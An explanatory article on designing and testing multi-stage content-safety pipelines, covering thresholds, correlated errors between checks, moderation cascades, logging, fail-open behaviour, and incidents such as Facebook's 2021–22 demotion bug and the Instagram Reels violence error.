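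Unsupported claims were still common later in the year. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which about one claim in nine had no support in its cited sources. If such claims were spread evenly and independently, about 45% of five-claim summaries would contain at least one (1 − (8/9)⁵). An output check that compares each claim with its source could find unsupported claims, though some of them may be true. The same check would have approved the advice on eating rocks, because the satirical source supported it.

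A Munich court has ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words, which makes the company liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Google is challenging the decision (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*). If the ruling stands, linking to a reputable page won't excuse a summary that misstates the page, and companies will have a stronger reason to check the output.

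### Keeping private documents away from the model

Companies also use RAG to answer employees' questions from internal documents. Suppose an employee asks about job cuts, and the most relevant document is a board paper that only directors may open. The service should apply an eligibility rule at retrieval, so that the search returns only documents the employee may read.

Telling the model to keep the board paper secret is a much weaker protection. The employee could ask for a summary, a translation or a yes-or-no answer, and the model would have to recognise each of these as a disclosure. An output check would have the same difficulty with a paraphrase. She et al. cite research in which people extracted private material through a RAG system, as do Indira Saravanan and Fraser.

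Permissions are easier to enforce than harm rules because the company already has a list of who may open each file, so the filter doesn't have to estimate anything. As with harm labels, though, the filter has to check the current list on every request, including requests answered from storage. If the service saves an answer it wrote for a director and reuses it when an employee asks the same question, the employee learns what is in the board paper without retrieving it.

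## Setting thresholds and sharing the cost across stages

Most services run checks at several stages, and a team can't choose a good threshold for one check without knowing what the others catch. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 items a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. An early check at moderation catches 90% of the harmful items and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 900 harmful items and misses 100. It also stops 9,990 harmless items, about 92% of everything it stops.

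A late check then examines what the early check let through. Its catch rate, measured on all harmful items, is 80%. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, the late check catches 80 of the 100 missed items and leaves 20. If the two checks tend to miss the same items, the late check might catch only 30% of the 100 and leave 70.

A team that tests each check separately can't tell these cases apart. In the bad case, the late check, tested alone on all 1,000 items, would catch 770 of the 900 that the early check stops and 30 of the 100 that it misses, which is still 800 in total.

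### Why checks miss the same items

Two models trained on the same labels learn the same mistakes. If moderators marked drug advertisements as harmless because they didn't recognise a slang name, both models learn that the slang is harmless. Checks can also miss the same material because they use the same input. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video moderation system at ByteDance that examines a sample of frames from each video. If the harmful material appears in a single frame, the sample may leave it out, and in that case a later check that used the same frames would miss it too.

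Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Applied to missed items, it is

missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are unrelated. With miss rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.12ρ. If 70 of 1,000 items remain, the correlation is about 0.42. The result can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates, so at worst all 100 items remain.

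Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations for 15 open language models that judged whether factual claims were true. The average was 0.25 for written answers and between 0.26 and 0.42 for verdicts read from the models' internal activity, depending on the method and on whether the models came from the same family. Correlations of this size would leave between 50 and 70 harmful items in the example, although judging facts is a different task from detecting harm.

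Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. By one method, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which would leave 51 harmful items instead of 63. But if the less similar model were also less accurate and caught only 70% of harmful items, 66 would remain. In the experiments, the share of false claims that both models accepted was about 9% whether or not the models came from the same family.

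Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

A late check is more useful if it has different evidence, such as user reports or the search query, or if its training data includes items that the early check missed. For example, the first filter in the ByteDance system, using its older inputs, caught 72.3% of violations but only 33.3% of those that moderation had previously missed. Better descriptions of the videos raised these figures to 78.2% and 59.8%. The overall catch rate rose by only about six points, but a late check that improved in the same way would leave about 40 of every 100 items that the early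 check missed, instead of about 67.

Finding shared misses normally takes human labels. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute by testing both models on a claim and its opposite. For a post, these could be "this follows the rules" and "this breaks the rules". If both models label both statements true, they must share an error. But the test can't detect a shared error when both models consistently label a harmful post safe, because neither model's answers conflict.

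### Why the missed items get more than their share of views

After the early check, 989,110 items are left, and the 100 harmful ones make up about 0.01% of them. If ranking gives each harmful item ten times as many views as a harmless one, their share of views is

(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 989,010) ≈ 0.1%

Suppose the service answers 100 million requests a day and shows 50 items each time, all from that day's uploads. Users would see harmful items about 5 million times a day, compared with 500,000 if ranking treated all items alike. Removing the tenfold advantage that ranking gives harmful items would prevent as many harmful views as a late check that caught 90 of the 100 missed items.

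Pinterest measures the prevalence of policy-violating content every day, as a share of views. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the company samples popular and risky items more heavily, has a language model label them, and then corrects for the uneven sampling. They warn that false positives can dominate the result. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of what it flags is harmless.

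Pinterest keeps this labeller separate from the models that enforce its rules. In the example, a labeller that misses the same kinds of items as the two checks would miss most of the 70 remaining items and make the system look safer than it is.

Prevalence can also change when the checks stay the same. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after the company used language models to close gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% over the same period, and Meta attributes this rise to events in the world.

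### How the best threshold changes along the pipeline

A looser threshold catches more harmful items and wrongly stops more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harm is at that stage. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation models, combines the two kinds of error in one formula:

cost per item = (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate + prevalence × k × miss rate

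The number k says how many false positives are as bad as one miss. Suppose a check has a loose setting, which catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, and a strict setting, with rates of 70% and 0.1%. The formula gives the value of k above which the loose setting is better:

| Items the check receives | Harmful share | Loose setting is better if one miss is worse than |
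|---|---|---|
| New uploads | 0.1% | 45 false positives |
| What the early check let through | 0.01% | 445 false positives |
| A candidate pool near a harmful cluster | 1% | 4.5 false positives |

A good early check makes a loose late check harder to justify, because it leaves few harmful items to find. The figure of 445 is probably too low, since a late check tends to catch a smaller share of the items that an early check missed. Near a harmful cluster, a loose setting makes sense even for fairly mild harms.

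The best choice of model changes in the same way. In *Safety-Flag*, Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost in most conditions, but the smaller OLMo-2-7B was better when harmful content was rare. The test used only about 200 items per benchmark, so the model ranking is less certain than the general pattern.

### What early and late checks cost

The early check runs once per upload, or 1,000,000 times a day. A late check on 50 items in each of 100 million daily requests runs 5 billion times a day, 5,000 times as often as the early check. Yang and colleagues estimate that ByteDance's model costs about $180 per million videos. At that price, the early check costs $180 a day and the late one $900,000. Each of the company's AI chips handles 5.7 videos a second, so the early check would use about two chips and the late check about 10,000.

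Caching can remove most of this difference if the verdict depends only on the item. The late check then runs once for each item that reaches a list, and later requests reuse the stored verdict. If only 200,000 of the day's uploads reach a list, a late check with caching takes less compute than an early one. But the first request for each item has to wait for the verdict or leave the item out.

A verdict that also depends on the viewer's age group needs one stored copy per group, which still takes few resources. If the verdict depends on the viewer's history or the rest of the list, almost no stored verdicts can be reused, so the check has to use a small model or run on very few items.

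### When to send only doubtful items to a better model

Meta says that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are correct. The early check in the example would stop 900 harmful items and 9,990 harmless ones a day, so it would be right only 8% of the time. To match Meta's figure while stopping the same 900 harmful items, it could stop only about 89 harmless ones a day. A platform can't reasonably remove items on such weak evidence, but it can send them to a model that uses more compute for a decision, an arrangement also called a cascade.

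Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check per item, c₂ the cost of the expensive model, and f the share of items that the cheap check passes on. The cascade costs c₁ + f × c₂ per item, and running the expensive model on everything costs c₂. The cascade is therefore cheaper to run if

f < 1 − c₁ / c₂

Yang and colleagues estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost $3,444 per million videos. If the cheap check costs $180 per million, the cascade costs less than running Gemini on every video as long as the cheap check passes on fewer than about 95% of them. In the example, it passes on the 10,890 flagged items, or 1.1%, so the cascade costs about $218 a day, compared with $3,444 for Gemini alone.

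The cascade also catches fewer harmful items. Suppose the expensive model has the late check's 80% catch rate, so it would catch 800 harmful items if it ran on everything. Suppose also that only 30 of those 800 are among the 100 harmful items that the early check misses. The cascade then catches 770, because those 100 items never reach the expensive model. It saves the platform about $3,226 a day and misses 30 more harmful items, or one for every $108 saved. The cascade is the better choice if stopping one more harmful item is worth less than $108 to the platform.

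If the two models' errors were unrelated, the cascade would catch only 720 items, and the break-even value would fall to about $40. Correlated errors make a late check worse at finding what an early check missed, but they help a cascade, because the first model flags more of the items the expensive model would catch. The cascade is also a better value than these figures show, because it stops a harmless item only when both models flag it.

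A team can also send some of the remaining items to the expensive model. Sending one more item is worthwhile if

h × r × v > c₂

where h is the estimated chance that the item is harmful, r is the chance that the expensive model would catch it, and v is the value of stopping it. If v is $100 and r is 30%, h has to exceed about 0.0115%. The items that the early check passed are harmful 0.0101% of the time on average. Sending all of them isn't quite worth the money, but sending the riskier ones is. For a human reviewer who costs 50 cents per item and catches 80% of harmful ones, h would have to exceed 0.625%.

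The lightweight check's catch rate should take priority because no one reviews the items it clears. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) recommends that a language model used as a filter before human review reach a minimum catch rate and then clear as many harmless items as possible.

The team also has to decide which items are doubtful enough to pass on. If the goal is to reduce the harm from mistakes, the formula above is a better guide than whether human moderators would disagree about an item. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that such disagreement is almost unrelated to the risk of a harmful mistake.

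### Setting two thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal risk control sets a single threshold from held-out data. *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) extends it to two-stage search. One threshold, λ, determines which documents the retrieval stage passes on, and the other, γ, determines which of those the ranking stage keeps. Raising either one makes the lists longer.

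Each stage has its own loss and its own limit on the average loss:

- The retrieval loss is the share of relevant documents that the retrieval stage misses.
- The ranking loss is the share of highly relevant documents missing from the final list, with more weight on the most relevant. If a query has two such documents, losing the better one costs 0.61 and losing the other costs 0.39.

The team has to choose the retrieval threshold λ and the ranking threshold γ together, because ranking can't restore a document that retrieval dropped. The method first finds the lowest λ that meets the retrieval limit, say 0.30. It then finds the lowest λ at which the ranking limit would hold if the ranking stage kept everything it received, say 0.45. λ must be at least 0.45, the higher of the two values. For each permitted λ, the method finds the lowest γ that meets the ranking limit. Among the resulting pairs,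 Xu and colleagues choose the one with the shortest final lists.

The retrieval stage has a finite-sample guarantee, which holds for the actual number of held-out queries, but the ranking stage's guarantee is only asymptotic, so it holds as the number of queries grows without limit. The method chooses γ using the same queries that it already used to choose λ, so they are no longer a fresh test.

In the experiments the difference was tiny. With a ranking limit of 20%, the average loss was 20.06% on one search dataset and 20.14% on another. The method can give a finite-sample guarantee for both stages if the team sets each threshold on separate data and knows a value of λ high enough for every query to be able to meet the ranking limit. Xu and colleagues note that this value is unknown in practice, so they estimated it.

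The retrieval stage missed only about 0.5% of relevant documents on the first collection, although the limit was 10%. Retrieving nearly everything made the final lists shorter but gave the ranking model more to process. A team that wants to save computing power can include the size of the candidate pool when choosing between pairs.

### Changing the limits from relevance to harm

Both losses measure missing relevant documents, so a system could meet both limits and still return harmful pages. To control harm, a team needs a different loss, such as the number of harmful items shown divided by a fixed number of places. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* limits something similar, the share of videos that users flag, but with only one threshold.

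The team also has to redefine the thresholds so that a higher value means a stricter check, because relevance losses fall as the lists grow, while harm usually rises. It should still keep a limit on missing relevant items, because an empty list satisfies any limit on harm. The harm limit usually favors shorter lists and the relevance limit favors longer ones, so if the candidate pool has too few safe items, there may be no pair of thresholds that satisfies both.

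With backfill, harm can still rise as a threshold gets stricter. Xu and colleagues extend their single-threshold remedy by assigning each pair of thresholds the highest loss at that pair or any higher pair.

### Dividing one limit among several stages

*MultiRisk* (2025) sets several thresholds one after another, and each loss can depend on the thresholds set before it. Under certain conditions, it gives a finite-sample guarantee for every stage's limit.

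*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides one overall limit among the stages of a cascade. The method is for question answering, where a small model either answers or passes the question to a larger one. Only one model's answer can be accepted, so the wrong answers accepted at each stage add up to the total.

The same addition works for the moderation cascade. The cheap check clears 100 harmful items, which is 0.01% of all uploads. The expensive model sees the other 900 and clears 130, or 0.013%. The total is 0.023%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the expensive model would clear 180 of the 900 and the total would be 0.028%, but it would still be the sum of what the two stages clear. If the overall limit is 0.03%, the team could allow each stage 0.015%. Each stage gets its own random sample of n uploads and passes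 if

(harmful items cleared + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ its share of the limit

With a share of 0.015%, a stage needs at least 6,666 labelled uploads to pass even if it makes no mistakes, and in practice far more. Sun and colleagues tested the method with an overall limit of 45% wrong answers, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform on harms this rare. Their guarantee also excludes answers from the fallback used when a stage fails its test, so a platform could satisfy it even if its fallback released everything unchecked.

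This addition doesn't work when an item has to get past every check, because a harmful item gets through only if all the checks miss it. Setting each threshold separately can then make the whole system stricter than it needs to be. *ConRAD* (2026) shows a similar problem in database searches that take three linked steps. With separate thresholds and a target of finding 50% of the correct answers, the system found 66%. With a target of 90%, it found 97.6%, but only 23% of its results were correct. The equivalent in a safety pipeline would be blocking many harmless items to achieve a higher catch rate than the target. *PASC* (2026) instead sets a single threshold for all stages, based on the least certain stage in each example.

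### Moderation cascades in industry

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a cascade that Google used to find sexual content in image advertisements. The system started with 400 million images from a 30-day period and selected those that resembled known violations, came from accounts with earlier violations, or scored high on older models. Removing duplicates and sampling the rest left about 400,000 images for a language model to review. The system then copied each verdict to near-identical images, which doubled the number of advertisements it labelled as violations.

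The cascade labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of violating image ads under that policy. Copying verdicts saves a lot of work but also spreads any mistakes in them. An unfamiliar kind of violation from an account with a clean record may never reach the language model.

TikTok's cascade has a similar weakness. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast filter that compares new videos with a set of known risky ones and passes on only the closest matches, clearing the other 97.5%. The whole cascade uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on every video. By the formula above, it should use at least 2.5%, so the two figures probably come from different measurements. Automatic enforcement rose by 41% and precision by 19%. But the 50,000 test videos came from those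 the filter had passed on, so the test can't show how many harmful videos the filter cleared.

TikTok's European report for the second half of 2025, as cited in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), counts about 112 million removals, 93.8% of them without human review. It reports that 97.6% of automated decisions proved correct. If that rate applied to all the automated removals, about 2.5 million would have been mistakes.

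ByteDance's newer system combines a filter with a small model that makes most decisions and a second model that compares doubtful videos with past violations. In simulations, the share of views that went to missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146%. The system also replaced more than 1,000 single-rule models.

Catching a few more violations can produce many more false flags. The comparison with past violations raised the catch rate on previously missed violations from 51.1% to 53.6%, but lowered precision from 85.4% to 78.3%. The share of videos flagged rose from 1.34% to 1.48%, or 1,400 more flags per million videos, of which only about 145 were correct. That many false flags may be acceptable when screening for child abuse, but is hard to justify for clickbait.

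AI companies also use cascades for generated text and images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small, fast classifiers with high catch rates pick out material related to biology or self-harm, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of total computing power.

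## Testing each stage and finding checks that have failed

Even with well-chosen thresholds, a check in a long pipeline can stop working without anyone noticing, because another check removes most of the same items or the feed still looks normal. A team that measures only the final list will discover the failure late and won't know which stage to repair.

### Following items through the pipeline

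A useful log follows one request through every stage. For each item, it records whether the stage kept it, the reason for any removal, its score before and after any penalty, and the version of the label or model behind the decision. It also needs separate entries for "checked and passed" and "not checked". If both look the same, engineers can't tell from the log that a check has stopped running.

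Such logs get large. A service with 100 million requests a day and 500 candidates per request would write 50 billion rows a day for the first stage alone. Logging one request in 10,000 reduces this to 5 million. The program should pick requests at random as they arrive and log the chosen ones at every stage, because a separate sample at each stage would make it impossible to follow an item from one stage to the next. The counts should also add up. If 500 items enter a stage, 480 leave it and the log gives reasons for only 15 removals, something removed five items without recording why.

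Logging the reason for a removal also helps when a check removes too much. On 17 October 2026, Meta's automated systems took the Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings offline, and some users suspected political censorship. Meta first blamed a jump in the account's activity. A day later, it said engineers had traced the mistake mainly to an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts through the account in rapid bursts (Hutchinson, 2026, *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*).

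The log shows only what the pipeline did, so people or a separate labelling model have to judge a random sample of items from each stage to determine whether its decisions were right.

### A clean list from a worsening pool

Suppose a feed gathers 500 posts per request. Ranking selects 50 without considering harm, and a final check removes every harmful one before the feed shows up to 35. Then a new candidate source gradually fills the pool with harmful posts:

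| Average per request | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts in the pool of 500 | 10 | 50 | 120 | 200 |
| Harmful posts among the 50 selected | 1 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Posts the final check removes | 1 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Posts shown | 35 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Harmful posts shown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By week 4, the feed's safety depends heavily on one check, although the last row shows that the feed is as safe as it was in week 1. If that check let everything through, the average feed of 35 posts would contain 0.7 harmful posts in week 1 and 14 in week 4. The only visible sign of the change is that feeds get shorter in week 4, which a team could easily mistake for a relevance problem.

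A real check would also miss some harmful posts. If it missed 1% of them, harmful posts would rise from 0.02% of the posts shown in week 1 to 0.11% in week 2 and 0.66% in week 4. A sample of 1,000 shown posts would probably contain no harmful posts in week 1 and about one in week 2, too small a difference to notice. A sample of 1,000 from the candidate pool would contain about 20 harmful posts in week 1 and 100 in week 2. Sampling the pool therefore reveals the problem earlier with the same amount of labelling.

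A problem that affects few users can barely change the average. If the share of harmful items rises from 2% to 52% for one user in 100 and stays at 2% for everyone else, the overall share rises only to 2.5%. The team should also calculate this share separately for teenagers, for each language and for users near known harmful clusters.

### Test items and switched-off checks

A team can test whether the pipeline acts on a label by uploading two copies of a harmless video, such as a plain grey card, and marking one as barred. Only test accounts should be able to receive them. If the unmarked copy appears and the marked one doesn't, the label works. Without the unmarked copy, the team couldn't tell whether the label blocked the marked one or the video matched nobody's interests. The copies should go into separate requests because a filter for duplicates may otherwise remove one. The team can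 test a demotion by comparing the two copies' positions.

The test has to run continually, because some faults come and go. If a fault affects 30% of requests, ten tests will miss it about 3% of the time. If it affects 1%, the team needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

To test whether the classifier recognises harm, which grey cards don't do, the team can run items that moderators have already confirmed as harmful through a copy of the pipeline that no user can reach. To test hash matching, it can add a harmless file's hash to that copy's list of known abuse images. The team also needs to test the settings that users see. *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* (Chen, 2026) describes an outside study that made that claim.

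The team can measure what a check contributes by replaying logged requests with the check switched off and counting the additional harmful items that get through. In the earlier example, where two checks screen 1,000 harmful items and tend to miss the same ones, switching off the late check lets 30 more through, although it would catch 800 on its own. Switching off the early check lets 130 more through.

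The team shouldn't remove the late check just because it catches only 30 items that the other check misses. Either check can catch another 770 items, so each is a backup for the other. When the team tests the pipeline with one check switched off, it should replay the request all the way to the final list, because the change affects what later stages receive and how many gaps they have to fill. It shouldn't run this test on real users if the check guards against serious harms.

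### Why a saved candidate pool hides first-stage changes

Engineers often test a new ranker offline by giving it candidate pools saved from past requests. This is a fair way to compare rankers, but it can't test a new candidate generator, because the saved pools contain only what the old one found. If the new generator fetches 200 harmful posts per request and the old one fetched 10, a test on the saved pools will still give the same result.

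Running the new generator on past requests solves only part of the problem, because some of its candidates may have no harm labels. Suppose it returns 500 candidates, of which 300 were in the old pools and have labels, and 200 are new and don't. If three of the labelled posts and 40 of the unlabelled ones are harmful, the true share is 8.6%, but counting unlabelled posts as safe gives 0.6%. The team has to label a sample of the new candidates before it can trust the result.

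A team can also run the new generator on live requests and put its candidates through the later stages without showing users the results. This test uses more computing power, but it covers current posts and users and shows whether the thresholds of the later checks still suit the new pool. It can't show how users would react to items they haven't seen.

### Setting alerts

Alerts should cover what each check does as well as how much harm remains. Useful figures include removals by reason, the average penalty, the age of the labels and the share of items without a verdict. A sudden drop in removals may mean that there is less harmful content or that a check has stopped. In early 2025 Facebook acted on less content under its organised hate rules because of a bug, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Bugs can also make checks act on content they should leave alone.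 One briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025, the company disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Comparing each day only with the day before misses slow changes. In the table, the harmful share of the pool grows 20-fold in three weeks, but if growth is smooth within each week, the daily rise never exceeds about 26%. An alert set for a 50% daily rise would never go off. An alert set for a 50% rise over a fixed earlier period would go off within two days.

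Changes in measurement can also look like changes in harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* attributed an apparent rise that quarter in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram to improved measurement, and said views of such content had not increased. In the last quarter of that year, the figure rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to new training and procedures for its reviewers. A team can avoid this confusion by having the new reviewers or model relabel an old sample. If the old sample's harmful share rises as much as the current figure did, the content probably hasn't changed.

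### Facebook's demotions fail for months

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook should have demoted posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared false claims, but views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause, and the surge faded after a few weeks but kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During that time, Facebook also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. AI Incident Database's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), a copy of an article in The Verge, describes the engineers' internal report.

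The fault was in ranking or in the data that ranking received, because Facebook could still delete posts that clearly broke its rules. Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesperson, blamed a software bug and said the company had detected inconsistent demotion on five occasions. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, so a test that first year might well have found nothing. Meta hasn't explained whether the harm scores were missing or the ranker didn't use them.

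Osborne said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on what people saw, because very few posts are eligible for demotion. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) complained that Osborne gave no data to support this. Even if Osborne was right, site-wide figures are a poor way to find such a fault. If demoted posts normally get 1% of all views, a 30% rise takes them only to 1.3%. An alert that tracked views of demoted posts separately would have shown the full 30% rise. A pair of test posts, one with a demotion label and one without, could have shown that the label had stopped working.

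### Violent videos fill Instagram Reels

On 26 February 2025, Instagram's short video feed, Reels, showed people around the world one video after another of real violence and death. For 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence*, a reporter spent 15 minutes scrolling through the feed of a user who normally saw dogs and bikes. Most of the videos were behind a "sensitive content" warning. Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error, but it didn't explain the cause. According to Duffy (2025), in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, the company said the error was unrelated to the looser moderation rules it had announced that January.

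The warnings help identify the stage that failed. Instagram had already labelled these videos, and the app could still read the labels when it displayed them. The failure therefore probably came after labelling, when candidate generation or a later stage should have kept the videos out. Some users saw gore even with Sensitive Content Control at its strictest setting, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025).

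The age of some videos supports the same conclusion. Matthew Furman, who ran more than 40 accounts that posted graphic videos, told CBS News that posts from a few months earlier went viral that day and brought in about 200,000 followers. A failure to screen new uploads would not explain why these older posts spread.

Several faults could still have produced the same feed. Candidate generation might have stopped reading the labels, or ranking might have lost its harm penalty or added it instead of subtracting it. Logs from each stage would quickly narrow this down. An unusually large number of labelled videos in the candidate pool would suggest a fault in candidate generation, while a normal pool with those videos at the top of the ranked list would suggest a fault in ranking.

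Meta reported no notable change in violent content on Instagram for that quarter, but the incident could still have been large. The company's prevalence figures cover only content that breaks its rules, so they leave out the graphic videos that Instagram allows behind warnings. A quarterly average also barely reflects a one-day fault. Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Instagram at 0.14–0.15% in the second quarter of 2026. If a rate of 0.15% rose tenfold for one day in 90, the average would rise only to 0.165%.

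### Pinterest's emails to Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, ended her life in November 2017. At the inquest in September 2022, the court heard that Pinterest had sent her emails with titles such as "10 depression pins you might like" (a pin is an image or link that users save). Pinterest apologised while Judson Hoffman, its head of community operations, was giving evidence, according to The Independent's *Pinterest ‘sorry’ after Molly Russell was sent email promoting ‘10 depression pins’*.

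Molly Russell had saved 469 pins to a board of mostly negative material and 155 to a more positive one, according to The Independent's article *Molly Russell*. A recommender that weighted every pin equally would take about three quarters of its input from the negative board. The evidence reported from the inquest doesn't show how Pinterest chose the pins for its emails, so we can't assign the fault to one stage.

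Pinterest probably had no adequate check for this kind of harm in either its emails or its website, rather than a website check that the emails skipped. Hoffman admitted that the site itself was "not safe" when Molly used it, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety*, a statement from the family's lawyers.

Email made the problem worse because it brought the material to Molly without her opening the site. The titles were also a problem, because a check on each pin might pass all ten while the title still promotes depression as if it were a hobby. Any text the system writes around its recommendations therefore needs its own check.

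The coroner found that unsafe online content contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way", according to the BBC's *In her own words*. This finding covers content she saw on several services, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the emails.

### Missing data, bypassed surfaces and stale labels

A score can change without any program reporting an error. In July 2026, X's head of product said the company had noticed that its algorithm lacked data on which users follow each other. This made friends appear less often in people's replies, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). Around the time of the fix, the share of followed accounts in the first 300 items of one user's feed rose from 27% to 37%, according to thezvi's *Twitter Thoughts For You*, though other changes may have contributed.

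Missing data is more dangerous in a harm score because many programs replace a missing number with zero, and a harm estimate of zero means that an item is perfectly safe. The penalty λh then becomes zero, and the ranker keeps running normally. Missing estimates should have their own code, and the team should set an alert on how often that code appears.

A wrong score may not be obvious from the feed. In October 2026, many Instagram users were getting recommendations for Creed's 1999 song "Higher", and others for a song by Soulja Boy. *Social Media Platform Apologizes to 1990s Rock Band* (Catlin, 2026) reports that Instagram said it had recommended "Higher" to more people than intended, while the Soulja Boy song was genuinely popular. No one could have told the two cases apart without the company's own data.

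A check can also work on one surface but never run on another. CBS News found more than 300 accounts that Instagram recommended under "suggested for you" even though Instagram had flagged some of their posts as sensitive. Under Instagram's rules, such posts may not be eligible for recommendation. The program that suggests accounts may not use the labels on their posts, or Instagram may apply a different rule to accounts.

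To find surfaces that skip the check, a team needs a list of every program that can show an item, including notifications, emails and account suggestions. It should then send the pair of test videos through each one. The team can also make the check harder to skip. For example, the server that delivers videos could refuse any request without a recent verdict. A new surface without the check would then show no videos, and its developers would notice at once.

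Stored lists and labels can also be out of date. X keeps scored posts for only three minutes, but someone may open an email days after the system chose its contents. The test suggested for X's stored posts works for every surface if the team also times how long each one keeps showing a barred video. For email, the service can load the pictures and check the labels when the user opens the message, though it can't change a title it has already sent.

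### Failing open and failing closed

When a check such as X's visibility service doesn't respond in time, the pipeline can fail open (show the unchecked items) or fail closed (leave them out).

Even a few timeouts can matter if the pipeline fails open. If a check misses a share m of harmful items when it runs, and a share t of its calls time out, the share that gets through is

m + t × (1 − m)

When m and t are both 1%, this comes to 1.99%, about twice the figure for a check that never times out. Timeouts have a larger relative effect when the check is more accurate.

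Timeouts also tend to happen when users most need the check. A riot or terrorist attack can bring a surge in violent footage, along with a surge in traffic that may slow the check. Someone who knows that the pipeline fails open may also cause a timeout on purpose, for instance with a video that takes unusually long to analyse.

Failing closed avoids these problems but can leave feeds empty. With 100 million requests a day, a one-hour outage affects about 4.2 million requests. By the figures in the earlier table, failing open for that hour would lead to about 2.9 million views of harmful posts in week 1 and 58 million in week 4. The case for failing closed gets stronger as harmful posts make up more of the pool. But if an empty feed is the only alternative, engineers will be under pressure to switch the check off, which would make the service fail open anyway.

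The best response depends on the harm and on what the service can show instead:

| What the check looks for | What to do if it doesn't answer |
|---|---|
| Known abuse images at upload | Delay publication until the check has run |
| Graphic violence or self-harm in a feed | Use a recent stored verdict; otherwise leave the item out and fill the gap from a list that has already passed |
| Clickbait or repetition | Show the items |
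| Unsupported medical claims in an AI answer | Show links to the sources without the answer |

A team should test how the pipeline responds when a check is unavailable by cutting the connection to the check in a copy of the pipeline. It should also test recovery, because a list the system stored during an outage may still contain unchecked items after the check is working again. The system should mark those items as unchecked and either check them or delete the list before using it again.

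## What outside auditors and regulators can see of the early stages

A platform's engineers can follow an item through their logs from one stage to the next. Outsiders usually have only the list that a user saw and must guess how the pipeline produced it. Bekavac and Mayer note that methods based on such lists can show how a system behaves, but not why.

### What test accounts and donated data record

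A test account, also called a sock puppet, is an account a researcher or a program operates to imitate a user. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a question, write user profiles and sequences of actions, carry out the actions, and record what the platform recommends. Donated data come from real people, who send researchers their viewing history or install a browser extension that records their feed.

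Test accounts let researchers change one fact at a time without watching real children. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of what YouTube offers in Kyrgyzstan, used them partly for that reason. Donated data are better evidence of what people receive. Neither method records the candidate items that the pipeline dropped.

Suppose a test account registered to a 13-year-old receives a list of 20 videos, four of which encourage self-harm. The candidate pool may have held only 16 safe videos, so no ranking could have filled the list safely. Or the pool may have held hundreds of safe videos, but the ranker had lost its harm estimates. Or the ranker may ignore harm by design, and the final filter that should have removed the four videos timed out. Each failure needs a different repair, but an auditor's recording of the list would look the same in all three cases.

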